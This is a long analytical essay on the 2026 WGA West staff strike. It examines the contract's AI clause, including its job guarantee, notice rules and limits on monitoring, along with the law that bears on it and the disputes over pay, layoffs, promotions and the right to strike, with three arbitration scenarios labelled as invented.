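In that draft, Tippy and colleagues labeled the whole AI article as accepted. The label is dated March, with the day left blank, so the staff union may have accepted the article somewhat before the 26th. The article's wording is identical to the Guild's draft of 2 February, except that its number changed from 32 to 31.

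The Guild had therefore offered these exact terms 15 days before the walkout, and they were unchanged after more than five weeks of striking.

The same draft may contain a trace of the monitoring demand. Under working conditions, it has a heading, "Workload Boundaries and Evaluation Protocols", which the staff union labeled as withdrawn, with no text beneath it. The heading suggests limits on how the Guild could assess its employees. Those limits may have included the restrictions on AI, though this is a guess.

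The Guild confirmed the acceptance in its summary of 28 April, writing next to its own AI terms that the staff union "has accepted the Guild's proposal". The staff union had dropped the monitoring ban. The complaint about productivity and attendance tools no longer appeared, and none of the union's remaining demands in the summary was about AI.

The two documents together are strong evidence, because the parties disagreed about almost everything else at the time and had no reason to help each other. The April summary also shows that the staff union kept its concession after the Guild had not accepted the March draft. The union could have responded by reviving its old demands, but it evidently didn't revive those on AI.

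The World Socialist Web Site (2026), a Trotskyist outlet hostile to the leadership of established unions, complained that the staff union had softened several demands in the March draft, including the one on AI. "Softened" understates the change on monitoring, where the staff union gave up the ban and got nothing specific in return.

### Why the staff union gave way

The staff union doesn't appear to have explained this decision publicly. It came closest in the letter that accompanied the draft, where Tippy and colleagues wrote that the package addressed "the concerns management has expressed" as well as the core matters their members were fighting for. The monitoring ban was probably one of those concerns, since the Guild had objected to it in both of its comparisons and on its page for members.

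The concession also fits with others in the same draft, in which the staff union accepted most of the Guild's terms on remote work and withdrew a demand for extended health coverage after layoffs. By 28 April it had also accepted the Guild's proposals on health and pension benefits, holidays and leave. It seems to have been giving up secondary demands so that it could hold out on pay, promotions, layoffs and the right to strike, which was sensible after more than five weeks without wages.

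The staff union may also have thought that other parts of the contract would deal with the worst abuses. Under the just-cause rule agreed in December, if a manager dismissed an employee because of a productivity score, the staff union could make the Guild defend the score in front of an arbitrator. That would be a check on discipline, but only after the employee had been dismissed, and it would not help someone who disliked having software count their calls.

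The draft also included a general rule on workplace changes. In October, the staff union accepted language under which management kept every right that the contract did not expressly limit. In November, it accepted a requirement that the Guild give about two weeks' notice before changing a mandatory subject of bargaining that the contract did not cover, and bargain as federal law requires. The labor board held in *Colgate-Palmolive* (1997) that hidden workplace cameras are a mandatory subject, and the same reasoning would probably apply to new software that monitors individual employees. The staff union would then have a right to bargain over the software but not to refuse it, and the Guild could keep the tools it was already using.

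### What California law offered without a contract clause

State law gave the staff few protections on AI beyond any they could win in the talks. California's main privacy statute, the California Consumer Privacy Act, applies to for-profit businesses, so it would generally not cover employees of the Guild, a non-profit. The act lets employees of covered businesses ask what personal data their employer holds about them. Regulations under the act add duties for employers that use automated systems to make important decisions about workers, and employers already using such systems have until January 2027 to comply.

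The state's labor federation had sponsored a broader bill, Senate Bill 7, which supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act. It would have required employers to tell workers when an automated system played a part in decisions about their jobs, and barred employers from relying solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss someone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, partly because he thought its notice rules would burden businesses even when they used harmless tools. A few months later, the Guild made much the same argument against its employees' proposal.

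California's Civil Rights Council had regulations in force from October 2025 that covered the Guild. An employer may be liable under them if an automated system discriminates on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability, and it must keep relevant records for four years. The regulations would help an employee whose disability made them slower at a task timed by software. They would not stop the Guild from timing everyone, provided the results did not discriminate unlawfully.

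Older privacy laws cover particular kinds of monitoring. California, for example, generally requires everyone on a confidential call to consent before anyone records it, but software can count calls and measure their length without recording them. The state constitution also protects privacy against private employers, but courts weigh that right against the employer's reasons for monitoring, and employees have a weaker case if the employer has told them about it. A contract clause that kept AI out of evaluations would have given the Guild's staff considerably more protection than any of these laws.

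### Did management fail to address AI?

In the Los Angeles Times article *Writers Guild of America's staff union authorizes strike, weeks before major negotiations*, Davies reported the staff union's claim that management had "dismissed" its staff's needs. A union flier listed AI protections among the issues in the contract. On the day of the walkout, the staff union told TheWrap that management had shown no intention of agreeing on "most of WGSU's core issues". These statements could suggest that the Guild had failed to address AI.

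That conclusion is wrong about job losses. The Guild had made its promise by 17 January and put it into contract language by 2 February, and the staff union later accepted that language unchanged. The conclusion covers only "most" of the core issues, though, and job losses seem to be an exception.

The staff had a much better case on monitoring. The Guild probably gave up little by making its promise about jobs, since it said it had no plans to use generative AI. Restrictions on monitoring would have affected things it was already doing, and its published position on them did not change. It explained several times why the staff union's wording was too broad, but it doesn't appear to have proposed narrower wording, even after the staff union seems to have limited part of the ban. To the staff, the Guild had conceded the AI question that mattered less to it and declined to negotiate seriously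 on the other.

In its chart, the staff union complained that the Guild could act without bargaining over the decision, a claim that is harder to assess. On its page for members, WGAW said it would bargain over both "the decision and effects" of using AI, as federal law requires. Its draft article committed it only to whatever bargaining obligation the law imposed. For surveillance and discipline, the difference may not matter much, because the law probably requires bargaining over the decision in most such cases. For job applicants, however, the labor board ruled in *Star Tribune* (1989) that an employer need not bargain over drug tests, because applicants are not yet employees. By the same logic, the Guild could probably use AI to screen outside applicants without bargaining over it, so the staff union's complaint was at least partly correct.

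The Guild may have offered more in bargaining than it put in its published drafts, and the law did not require it to make any concession on monitoring. Monitoring also seems not to have been among the staff union's highest priorities, since the union gave up the ban in March and stayed on strike for six more weeks over other issues. The Guild agreed early to protect jobs from AI, so the record supports criticizing it only for never publicly offering a specific limit on using AI to evaluate staff.

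## What the agreed AI clause does and does not protect

The AI article's one strong promise is that the Guild's use of generative or agentic AI may not reduce the number of positions in the bargaining unit. The other paragraphs define the technology, provide for notice and discussion, restrict the use of data, and give the staff union a way to enforce these terms. The article gives much less protection to an employee whose job changes but is not eliminated.

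Neither side appears to have published the contract that the staff ratified on 9 May. The best guide to its AI terms is the article that both sides had accepted by late March, which appears in the draft from Tippy and colleagues. TheWrap reported that the staff union's list of gains in the final deal includes protection of positions "from replacement by AI, temporary employees, and/or contractors", which fits the article's wording. The negotiators could have changed a few words in May, but they had no obvious reason to, since they were no longer arguing about AI.

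### What counts as AI

Paragraph A defines generative AI in the usual way and gives ChatGPT, Llama, MidJourney and Dall-E as examples. Its definition of agentic AI is fairly narrow, since the system must mimic human decision-making and act independently of a human. A program that prepares a claim for unpaid residuals and then waits for an employee to approve it is not acting independently, but it would probably still count as generative because it wrote the claim.

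The paragraph then makes two exclusions that could matter more than the definitions. The first covers "traditional AI" technologies and "those programmed to perform operational and analytical functions". The article doesn't define either phrase. "Traditional AI" usually means software that sorts, predicts or flags things, such as a spam filter. If the exclusion covers only that kind of software, it's reasonable, because staff don't need two months' notice of it.

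But "operational and analytical functions" describes most of what the Guild's staff do with software. Processing a residuals payment is operational, and checking it against a writer's contract is analytical. Read literally, the article would not cover a chatbot the Guild set up to analyze residuals statements. An arbitrator would probably reject that reading because it would leave the article with almost nothing to cover, and arbitrators try to avoid interpretations that make a clause pointless. The Guild could still make the argument, and the staff union would have to defeat it before the arbitrator considered any other question.

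The second exclusion is for "any technology or substantially similar technology currently used by Employer". The Guild hasn't published a list of that technology. Its email to staff on the first day of the strike mentions Outlook, and its list of jobs in the unit includes "Senior Epicor Accountants" (Epicor is a brand of business software). Makers of office software have been adding generative features, so some of the Guild's existing software may already include the technology the article is supposed to regulate.

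"Currently" could refer to when the clause was drafted, when it was ratified or when a later dispute arises. The last reading would be absurd, because the Guild could then exempt any tool by starting to use it. Ratification is the most sensible date, but without an inventory from May 2026, the two sides could disagree about which tools the Guild had then. "Substantially similar" is even harder to interpret. Two programs can do the same job with different technology, or use the same technology for jobs that affect employees very differently, and the article doesn't specify which kind of similarity counts.

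A tool that falls outside the definitions is still covered by the contract's general rule on workplace changes, which requires ten workdays' notice. But it doesn't trigger the longer notice, the paid training, the data limits or, most importantly, the guarantee on positions.

### Intentions, meetings and notice

In paragraph B, the Guild states that it "presently has no intent" to use generative or agentic AI, and no intent to use either in a way that would reduce positions. This restricts very little, because the Guild could change its mind the day after ratification without breaking it. The staff union could complain only if the statement was false when made, which would be hard to prove without internal documents. The exclusion for existing technology also makes the statement easier to satisfy. If anything the Guild already uses is by definition not generative AI, the Guild can truthfully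 say it has none.

Paragraph C commits the Guild to "engage the Union" about potential uses of AI through the joint labor-management committee. The commitment applies earlier than anything else in the article, because it covers uses that are only potential, whether or not they would affect working conditions. But it sets no deadline and doesn't require the Guild to share any information about a product.

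The committee can't block the Guild's decisions. Up to five union representatives and three from management meet every quarter to discuss problems and try to resolve them, and the agreed text gives them no power to decide by vote. Either side can ask for an extra meeting, but the other must agree. The Guild could therefore choose a tool between quarterly meetings and argue that it planned to raise the matter at the next one. The committee's main value is probably that the union's representatives can regularly ask, on paid time, what the Guild is considering.

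Paragraph D contains the firmer duties. If the Guild intends to use generative or agentic AI in a way that "will have an impact on a mandatory subject of bargaining", it must give the staff union at least 60 days' notice and meet any bargaining obligation under federal law. It must also provide paid training during work hours for any employee it requires to use the AI.

The sixty days' notice gives the staff union over six weeks more than the ordinary ten workdays to try the product, ask what data it keeps and prepare proposals. The weakness is that the Guild first judges whether a tool will affect a mandatory subject. If it decides that a tool won't, the union may hear nothing until employees see the effects. Using a chatbot to polish memos probably doesn't require notice, but using it to write the newsletter that a communications specialist used to write probably does, and the manager may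 not realize it.

The training right has limits too. The article sets no minimum length or standard for the training, and it gives employees no right to refuse to use AI. An employee whose work shrinks because a colleague uses AI has no right to training.

### What federal law requires anyway

The National Labor Relations Act already required the Guild to bargain before changing a mandatory subject of bargaining, but it's less clear whether a decision to replace work with software counts as one. In *Fibreboard* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a company had to bargain before replacing its maintenance workers with a contractor's employees who would do the same work more cheaply. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), it held that a company did not have to bargain over a decision to close part of its business for economic reasons, only over the effects on employees.

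Replacing a residuals coordinator with software looks more like *Fibreboard*, since the Guild would still be doing the same work and the savings would come from labor costs. But the Court in *Fibreboard* stressed that the company had made no capital investment and had not changed its basic operation. An employer that spent heavily on a new system and reorganized a department around it could argue that *Fibreboard* doesn't apply. The duty to bargain over the effects of the replacement, such as severance, retraining and reassignment, is much more certain.

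A duty to bargain also doesn't give the union a veto, because the labor board can't make the parties agree. The board emphasized this in a decision that the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) describes. After a real impasse, the Guild could generally introduce a new tool unless the contract forbade it.

The guarantee on positions forbids some of this, so it adds far more than the promise to obey federal law. The Guild can't escape it by bargaining and then declaring an impasse. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) reports a May 2026 ruling against a group of three Texas orchestras that had changed pay and emergency provisions in their musicians' contract before it expired. The board held that the musicians' union didn't have to bargain over the change and that the employer had no right to impose it. Likewise, if the Guild wanted to drop the guarantee in 2027, the staff union could refuse to discuss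 it.

The Guild's promise to bargain "under the National Labor Relations Act" repeats a duty it already has by law, but it also makes a failure to bargain a breach of contract, which the staff union can take to an arbitrator. Without the promise, the union would have to rely on the labor board's general counsel, who can decline to prosecute.

The other use concerns waiver. Employers often argue that a union gave up its right to bargain over a change by signing a contract that leaves broad powers to management. According to the NLRB's *Board Returns to 'Clear and Unmistakable Waiver' Standard*, the board's decision in *Endurance Environmental Solutions* restored the rule that a waiver must be clear and unmistakable, and overruled a 2019 decision that had made it easier for employers to avoid bargaining over workplace changes. In that case, a waste company installed security cameras on its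 trucks without bargaining with the drivers' union, according to the labor-law blog OnLabor (2024). The law firm Taft's *A New NLRB Majority* includes *Endurance* among the precedents that the board's new majority may overturn.

The Guild's contract has the kind of broad management-rights clause that would help an employer under the looser rule. But the AI article and the general provision on workplace changes both commit the Guild to meeting its bargaining obligations. That would make it harder for the Guild to argue, under either the looser rule or the stricter one, that the staff union had signed away its right to bargain.

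### Protecting positions rather than people

Under Paragraph E, the Guild's use of generative or agentic AI "shall not result in a reduction in bargaining unit positions". The paragraph makes no exception for business need, and it applies even if the Guild gave proper notice and didn't intend to cut jobs. The Guild made the same promise about contractors and subcontracting elsewhere in the contract, so it couldn't avoid this limit by sending residuals processing to an outside company that used AI and then claiming that the Guild itself wasn't using any.

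Both drafts state that nothing in the agreement prevents the Guild from hiring outside legal counsel. So if the Guild gave more of its arbitrations to a law firm that charged less because it used AI, the staff lawyers would have a much weaker claim than the residuals staff.

The article doesn't define "position" or give a starting number. The unit had about 115 employees in 2026, but an arbitrator could count filled jobs, budgeted jobs, or jobs in a particular classification, and one count can fall when another doesn't. If the Guild removed two residuals jobs and added two organizers, the unit would be the same size, but two people might be out of work.

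When WGAW summarized its proposals in January, it told writers that there would be no "job loss" from generative AI, and it used the same phrase in March and April. The promise itself concerns reductions in the unit's positions, which is different from whether a particular person keeps a job. If an employee retires and the Guild leaves the post empty, the unit has one fewer position even though nobody was dismissed. If the Guild dismisses an employee who struggles with a new AI tool and hires someone who is better at it, it needs just cause for the dismissal, but it has not broken the promise because the number of positions is unchanged.

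If an arbitrator found the clause's wording unclear, the Guild's public statements could help show what it meant. The staff union could quote "no job loss" on behalf of an employee who lost a job, and the Guild could quote it to argue that leaving a vacancy unfilled harms no one.

The promise also doesn't protect pay, hours or duties. In the Guild's February draft, the lowest salary was $69,900 for a residuals claims representative and $57,000 for a second-level residuals coordinator. If a representative left and the Guild hired a coordinator to supervise software that did the harder parts of the work, the number of positions would stay the same, but the job's minimum salary would fall by $12,900. Part-time employees also belong to the unit, so making a full-time job part-time wouldn't reduce the number of positions either. Neither change would breach the AI article, though the Guild would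 probably have to bargain over such changes, and other parts of the contract would protect a current employee's salary.

Two contracts that WGA East negotiated with news companies protect current employees instead. ABC News agreed, as part of its terms on generative AI, not to lay off any current staff employees, according to WGA East (2025). At CBS News 24/7, current staff who lose their jobs because of generative AI get one and a half times the usual severance, according to WGA East (2026). These terms do not protect the jobs after those employees leave. The clause that the Guild's staff got should preserve jobs for future employees, but it gives current employees less certainty.

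### Data, and the right to arbitrate

Paragraph F applies privacy law to data from generative and agentic systems and bars the Guild from using that data to undermine collective bargaining rights. The privacy provision adds few new rights, but it lets the staff union take a privacy violation to arbitration.

The second half would apply if, for example, the Guild used AI to search staff messages for signs of another strike vote. Federal law already prohibits much surveillance of union activity, so the main gain is again a faster or more convenient place to complain. The paragraph does not cover data from older software.

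The clause also doesn't cover ordinary performance monitoring. The staff union had accepted a separate article on annual evaluations, under which managers judge people on "observed or reported behavior" and criteria such as completed work. That article sets no rules for how managers may gather the information. It also bars grievances about the content of an evaluation, although the union can file one if a manager breaks the procedure. An employee who thinks an AI summary of their work is wrong could attach a written reply to the evaluation, but could get an arbitrator to review the underlying judgment only if the Guild later disciplined them.

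Paragraph G makes any violation of the article subject to grievance and arbitration. Without it, the staff union might have had to argue that promises such as the one to "engage" were enforceable. But the paragraph doesn't make the vague promises more precise. An arbitrator who found that the Guild had failed to consult the committee might only be able to order the Guild to consult it.

### How an AI grievance would run

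Under the March draft, the union has 15 business days to file a grievance, counted from when it became aware of the issue or reasonably should have, whichever is later. This is generous to a union that finds out late, but it can't file more than 12 months after the events, regardless of when it learned of them. If it misses either deadline, it loses the claim.

The meeting, the Guild's written answer and the union's demand for arbitration can each take another ten business days, for a total of 45, or about nine weeks. If the Guild doesn't answer, that counts as a denial, so the Guild can't block a case by ignoring it. Written arguments are due 30 days after the hearing, and the arbitrator should decide within 30 days after that. Neither draft sets a deadline for the hearing, which depends on when the arbitrator and the lawyers are free. The Guild doesn't have to switch the AI off in the meantime.

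The 12-month limit suits a dismissal, which happens on a known date, better than it suits AI, because software can take over a job gradually and the Guild might not decide to remove the position until much later. In the March comparison, WGAW reported that the staff union accepted the limit in general but wanted an exception for "continuing violations", meaning breaches that go on over time. The union appears to have dropped this exception in its draft two weeks later. It could still argue that the 12 months begin when the position disappears rather than when the software is introduced, and it would probably be right, since the reduction is what the Guild promised to avoid.

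Neither draft assigns the burden of proof. Arbitrators have long required employers to prove just cause for discipline, and unions to prove other breaches of contract. The staff union would therefore have to show that the tool was generative or agentic AI under the definitions, that the number of positions fell, and that the tool caused the fall.

Causation would usually be the hardest part. The article doesn't specify whether AI must be the only cause of a reduction, the main one or just one of several. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a criminal case, the Supreme Court read the similar phrase "results from" to mean that the harm would not have happened otherwise. An arbitrator wouldn't have to follow that decision, but might well apply the same test and ask whether the Guild would have kept the position if it had never bought the software.

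The Guild would have most of the evidence, but federal law requires an employer to give a union the relevant information it needs to judge a grievance. In the leading case, *NLRB v. Acme Industrial* (1967), a union wanted to know why a company was moving machinery out of its plant. The staff union could ask for the Guild's contract with the software company, its budget papers and its workload figures. If the Guild refused, an arbitrator could assume that the documents would have hurt the Guild's case.

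The arbitrator's power to fix a breach was less certain. In the Guild's February draft, an arbitrator's award could not "alter, modify, or amend" any Guild policy. Under that wording, an arbitrator might be unable to change a Guild AI policy that conflicted with the contract. The staff union was still proposing changes to the sentence in late March, and the final version isn't public.

The next three cases are invented. They assume that the final contract kept the March wording of the AI article.

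### Invented case: a residuals coordinator retires

A residuals coordinator retires in March 2027. The Guild gives her work to software that reads the studios' payment statements, works out what is unpaid and writes to the companies that owe it. The Guild never advertises her job, and the unit shrinks from 115 positions to 114.

The software produces letters, so it fits the definition of generative AI unless the Guild can show that the exclusion for operational and analytical functions applies. If it can't, the staff union has a good case, because the Guild promised not to reduce "positions", and it can reduce positions without dismissing anyone. The Guild would reply that nobody lost a job and that it never promised to fill every vacancy. Its best defense might be to show that it had created a new organizing job in the same year, so the unit as a whole was no smaller.

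If the program only compared payments with a table and filled in a standard letter, it would probably count as traditional software. The Guild could leave the job unfilled without breaking its promise on AI, though it might still have to give ten workdays' notice and bargain.

The staff union would also have to notice the unfilled post in time. Under the drafts, the Guild must tell the union about new hires but not about vacancies it decides not to fill. The union could find out from the seniority list, which the Guild must update at the start of each year or on reasonable request. If the union first learned of the unfilled post from the January 2028 list, it would still be within the 12 months and would have 15 business days to file. The retired coordinator would have lost no wages, so if the union won, the arbitrator would probably order the Guild to restore and advertise the post.

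### Invented case: an AI feature arrives in the call-tracking software

WGAW told its members that it already used technology for some monitoring. Suppose that for years it has used a program that counts the calls each employee answers. In an automatic update, the supplier adds a feature that transcribes and summarizes each call and scores the employee for helpfulness. A supervisor starts reading the scores.

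The Guild would argue that this is the same product from the same supplier, so it counts as technology the Guild already uses or something substantially similar. The staff union would reply that a program that counts calls is not much like one that listens to them and judges the speaker. An arbitrator could reasonably side with the union if similarity depends on what the software does to employees, or with the Guild if it depends on the product or its general purpose.

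If the union won that point, it could argue that the Guild owed it 60 days' notice. The Guild might answer that the supplier switched the feature on and that the Guild never "intended" to use it. That answer would work on the day of the update, but not for long once a supervisor began to rely on the scores. The Guild would also have to bargain over the change and comply with privacy law, including California's rules on recording confidential calls.

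If the Guild won, the staff would still have the ordinary ten workdays' notice and whatever bargaining federal law requires. *Endurance* is a useful comparison because the employer there also added recording devices, in that case cameras, to trucks that people already used at work.

The AI article would not prohibit the scores in either case. After honest bargaining, the Guild could probably use them, because the staff union had given up its proposed ban on AI in evaluations. An employee could challenge a warning that resulted from a low score, but could do little about simply having software grade their phone manner.

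### Invented case: a layoff six months after a new tool

Suppose that in January 2027 the Guild gives five communications specialists a generative tool that drafts emails and social media posts. It has given the full 60 days' notice, bargained and trained everyone. In July, after a bad year for writers' employment, dues fall short of the budget and the Guild lays off two of the five.

Giving notice in January would not excuse the Guild if the tool caused the layoffs, because the guarantee on positions is separate from the duty to give notice. The staff union would argue that three people could do the work of five only because they had the tool. The Guild would say that it ran out of money and would have had to cut jobs anyway.

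The best evidence would be what the Guild wrote before it bought the tool. If it predicted savings on salaries in a memo, the staff union would probably win the case. Otherwise the arbitrator would have to look at where the Guild made cuts. The budget explanation would look credible if the Guild made similar cuts in departments that had no AI, and much less credible if it cut only from the group of specialists with the new tool and that group still produced the same number of emails.

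The Guild might have needed to cut two jobs regardless of AI, but chosen these two because the tool made them easier to do without. AI would then explain who lost their jobs but not why the unit had two fewer positions, so on a strict reading the Guild would not have broken its promise. A clause that protected current employees from layoff because of AI would handle this case better.

The deadlines would cause less trouble here. The staff union would have 30 days' notice of the layoff, and its date would be clear. Even if the Guild argued that the 12 months began when it introduced the tool, only six would have passed. If the union won, the arbitrator could order the Guild to take the two employees back and pay their lost wages.

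### When the contract expires

The Guild's final offer was for a contract ending on 31 July 2028, according to WGAW, while the staff union wanted it to end in December 2027. The staff union later described the deal as having a three-year term, which fits the Guild's date if the three years begin with the August 2025 raise. The staff union's draft would have renewed the contract each year unless one side gave notice to change or end it, but the Guild's draft had no automatic renewal.

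After a contract expires, federal law requires the employer to keep most existing pay and working conditions in place until the two sides reach a new agreement or a genuine impasse. The guarantee on positions is a form of job security, so it would probably continue during that period, as would the 60 days' notice. The Guild could argue that it made the guarantee only for the length of the contract, but it's hard to judge the strength of that argument without the final text.

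The right to arbitrate generally doesn't continue after a contract expires. In *Litton Financial Printing v. NLRB* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a printing company did not have to arbitrate its layoff of ten workers after their contract had expired. An old contract's arbitration clause still applies if the main events happened before the contract ended, or if the workers had earned a right that was meant to outlast it. The Guild's staff could therefore arbitrate over a position that the Guild removed in July 2028, but probably not over one that it removed that September.

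For the September case, the staff would have to file a charge with the labor board and hope the general counsel took it up. They would also be free to strike again, since a promise not to strike normally ends with the contract. But if negotiations for a new contract reached an impasse, the Guild could put its final offer into effect, and that offer might not guarantee positions. The Guild could spend the life of the contract learning to use AI without cutting any jobs, then in 2028 try to bargain for the right to cut them.

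## The disputes over pay, layoffs and discipline, and the final deal

Once the staff union had accepted the AI article, most of the remaining disputes were about managers' discretion. The Guild wanted to keep choosing whom to promote, whom to lay off and what to offer a new hire. The staff union wanted written rules for these decisions, usually based on length of service. Holmes told TheWrap in February that the staff were looking for "a basic standard" on pay, promotion and discipline, and that the Guild wanted to be like any other corporate workplace. Members also complained of favoritism and arbitrary discipline in recent years, according to *WGA West Reaches a Deal to End Staff Union Strike* (2026).

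The staff union dropped two of its less realistic demands in its draft of 26 March. On 11 March it had still wanted at least four hours' overtime pay for any work outside an hourly employee's fixed schedule. WGAW pointed out that this would cover a single email sent at 7 p.m. The staff union had also wanted salaried employees to set their own schedules.

### The wage scale

The two sides almost agreed on starting pay. Under the Guild's final offer of 28 April, full-time salaries would start at $59,280, which is a new floor of $57,000 plus a 4% raise. The staff union wanted $59,737.60, or $457.60 a year more.

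The two sides were much further apart on pay for long service. In the draft from Tippy and colleagues, each of the eight pay grades has nine steps, the last for employees with 25 years' service. Each step pays 5% more than the one below, so the top step would pay about 48% more than the first. The Guild offered a scale starting in August 2027, modeled on the East guild's staff contract, with steps only up to the third year of service in a grade. It also offered "longevity" increases of 2% each after five, ten and fifteen years in a position. By WGAW's count, 28 employees would immediately get the five-year increase, 11 the ten-year increase and three the fifteen-year increase.

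The staff union's draft would also have moved long-serving employees up to four pay steps a year until their step matched their years of service. The Guild warned that some people could get 25% raises in the second year. That figure is the 5% general raise plus four steps of 5% each.

The staff argued that the Guild was wrong to compare their raises with the writers'. The Guild had given staff the same increases as writers over the past three years (5%, 3.5% and 3%). But those are increases in writers' minimum pay, and a writer may have an agent who can negotiate more. The staff had only their salaries, and the staff union said 64% of its members earned less than $84,850.

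The Guild's case was mainly about cost and control. It offered $800,000 in first-year raises, all from writers' dues and equal to about 9% of the unit's salaries. It also objected to the staff union's plan for new hires. It told writers that the plan would let the union go to arbitration if the Guild paid a lawyer with 15 years' experience more than the entry-level salary. The example was a little unfair, because the draft expressly allowed higher pay for experience. But the draft also required the Guild to agree with the union on how to measure that experience, which would have given the union real influence over hiring. According to WGAW, the staff union called this "co-governance".

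The Guild mostly won on the wage scale. The staff union's list of gains in the final deal, published by TheWrap, includes a scale modeled on the East guild's and longevity increases at five, ten and fifteen years. In late April, the staff union had asked for longevity increases based on total years at the Guild. The final terms instead count years in the same "position or grade", so an employee who moves sideways keeps their accumulated years, but one promoted to a higher grade apparently starts again.

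### Two employees under the final terms

The general raises in the deal match those in the Guild's final offer. They are 4% from 1 January 2026, 4% in August 2026 and 4% in August 2027, according to *WGA West Staff Reaches Tentative Contract Deal After Nearly Three-Month Strike* (Welk, 2026). The staff union describes this as at least 12%. The total is about 12.5% because each raise builds on the one before.

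The table tracks pay for an employee on the old minimum salary and for one earning $80,000, which already includes the 3% raise all staff received in August 2025. It excludes longevity increases and the new steps.

| Date | Change | Employee on $43,000 | Employee on $80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 August 2025 | New floor of $57,000 | $57,000 | $80,000 |
| 1 January 2026 | 4% raise | $59,280 | $83,200 |
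| August 2026 | 4% raise | $61,651 | $86,528 |
| August 2027 | 4% raise | $64,117 | $89,989 |

The employee on the old minimum ends up earning 49% more, and the new minimum alone accounts for about 33 points of that. The Guild had told writers that first-year raises would range from 7% to 38%. The top of that range matches this employee's raise of 37.9%, from $43,000 to $59,280.

The employee on $80,000 would have earned more under the staff union's March draft. In the Guild's pay grade 10, for example, the first step that gave at least a 5% raise paid $87,678. The general raise and one more step in 2027 would have brought the salary to $96,665 by the end of that year, about $6,700 more than under the deal.

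The strike had a fairly small effect on these numbers. The Guild had offered the $57,000 floor before the walkout. TheWrap reported in February that the Guild was also offering general raises of 3%, 4% and 3%, which would have brought the second employee's pay to $88,267 in August 2027. The final deal pays $1,722 a year more. Over the life of the contract, the better raises are worth roughly $3,000 to this employee, who lost about $18,000 in wages by striking.

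The lowest-paid staff recovered more of their lost wages because the new pay floor applies from 11 August 2025. For someone earning $43,000 before the deal, back pay up to the start of the strike would be about $7,600, compared with about $9,700 in lost wages. But much of that back pay comes from a floor the Guild was already offering, so it's hard to credit the strike with all of it.

### Layoffs by merit or by seniority

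The two sides agreed on much of the layoff procedure. The Guild could decide that it needed fewer people, but it would have to give 30 days' notice and lay off temporary workers first. Anyone it laid off would stay on a recall list for a year. Severance rose with length of service to a maximum of 95 days' pay. An employee with twelve years at the Guild would get 56 days' pay, or about $17,000 on a salary of $80,000.

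The Guild and the staff union disagreed about how to choose whom to lay off. In its final offer, the Guild would compare employees in the same classification within a department and generally keep the best performers. If two had "substantially similar" records, the one with less service would be laid off. Under the staff union's draft, the Guild would first ask for volunteers and then lay off the least senior person in the group. That person could then "bump" someone with even less service elsewhere in the Guild and take their job.

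The Guild told writers that bumping would cause a chain reaction. A specialist in the legal department could displace a less senior specialist, coordinator or assistant anywhere in the Guild, and the displaced employee could do the same to someone else. The concern was reasonable, since one layoff could disrupt several departments at an employer with 160 people. But the Guild didn't mention that the March draft allowed people to bump only into jobs they were qualified to do, so a legal specialist couldn't simply take over from a database administrator.

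Writers benefit when the Guild keeps its best employees, which supports its position on merit, but managers would decide who was best. Employees couldn't file a grievance about a low rating, so they would have had trouble challenging one until it led to their layoff. Hire dates are a crude way to choose whom to lay off, but they leave much less room for favoritism.

The staff union says it won seniority provisions in the final deal that "prioritize institutional knowledge". Since the Guild's final offer already used seniority to break ties, the new terms presumably give it more weight, but neither side has said how much. The staff union's list of gains doesn't mention bumping, which suggests the Guild kept it out.

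### Why the order of layoffs matters for automation

The AI article bars the Guild from cutting positions through its use of AI. The Guild can still lay people off if dues fall or it closes a program, and the article doesn't govern whom the Guild chooses.

Under a merit rule, AI could affect who is laid off without being the reason for the layoff. Suppose the Guild runs short of money and has to lay off one of three coordinators in a department that uses generative software. One has fourteen years' service and knows the older residuals agreements well, but is slow with the software. Another has two years' service and uses it to finish twice as many claims. A manager who ranked them by completed work would keep the newer coordinator. The manager could use the software's figures to do this, because the staff union had given up its ban on AI in evaluations. A seniority rule would protect the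 coordinator with fourteen years' service.

Seniority offers limited protection against automation. It doesn't reduce the number of layoffs, and it puts the newest employees at greater risk. It also protects employees only relative to others in the same group. If software had taken over most of the coordinators' work and the Guild then had a genuine financial reason to lay off all three, their hire dates wouldn't have helped them, but the right to bump into another department would have. For staff worried about automation, that right was probably more useful than the order of layoffs.

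### The right to strike and the contract's end date

In its February draft, WGAW proposed a broad no-strike clause that would have barred staff from any strike, picketing, slowdown, sympathy strike or "concerted interruption of any function" of the Guild while the contract lasted. Individuals could still have refused to cross another union's picket line. In return, the Guild would not have locked the staff out.

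The staff union offered to give up "economic or grievance" strikes, those over pay and conditions or contract disputes, but keep the right to strike over unfair labor practices. The Guild objected that the staff could then walk out over anything they considered an unfair labor practice, and noted that the writers' own contract with the studios has an equivalent no-strike clause.

The law already gave the staff union some of what it wanted. In *Mastro Plastics* (1956), the Supreme Court held that a general promise not to strike did not stop workers from striking over their employer's unfair labor practices. The labor board later limited this exception to serious violations. A union can give up the right, but only in clear language. Employees who use it take a risk, because if the board later finds no serious violation, they have broken the contract and the employer may be able to fire them.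 The staff therefore could not safely strike over anything they chose to call unfair, but the Guild still had a valid practical concern, since a ruling might come long after a strike had disrupted its work.

In late April the staff union offered to accept the no-strike terms in the East guild's staff contract, and the Guild refused. The final deal has what the staff union calls "a no-strike clause that both parties agree protects concerted activity", the legal term for employees acting together over their working conditions. This could mean that the staff kept the right to strike over serious unfair labor practices, or only that they kept a more modest right, such as holding a lunchtime protest without stopping work, which the Guild's February wording might have banned. Neither side has published the clause, so it isn't clear how much the Guild conceded.

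The contract's end date was a related dispute, since the Guild feared another staff strike during studio talks. In March, WGAW said on its page for members that the staff union wanted a contract that lined up with the writers' next negotiations, then expected in 2029. By 26 March the union had instead proposed the end of 2027, more than two years before the writers' new contract would expire. But the union's draft allowed yearly renewals, and two of them would have extended the staff contract to December 2029, when the Guild would be preparing for studio talks. The final deal appears to use the Guild's date, July 2028.

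### Promotions and discipline

The Guild also appears to have won on promotions, which the staff union doesn't list among its gains. The staff union wanted vacancies to go to the most senior applicant who could do the essential parts of the job "with minimal training". The Guild offered to interview the most senior internal applicant and consider seniority as one factor. According to Deadline, the Guild's memo of 28 April described the proposal as making seniority the exclusive factor. That was an exaggeration, because the draft required the applicant to be able to do the job and let the Guild pass someone over in "significant and profound circumstances". But a much better candidate with less service would usually have lost.

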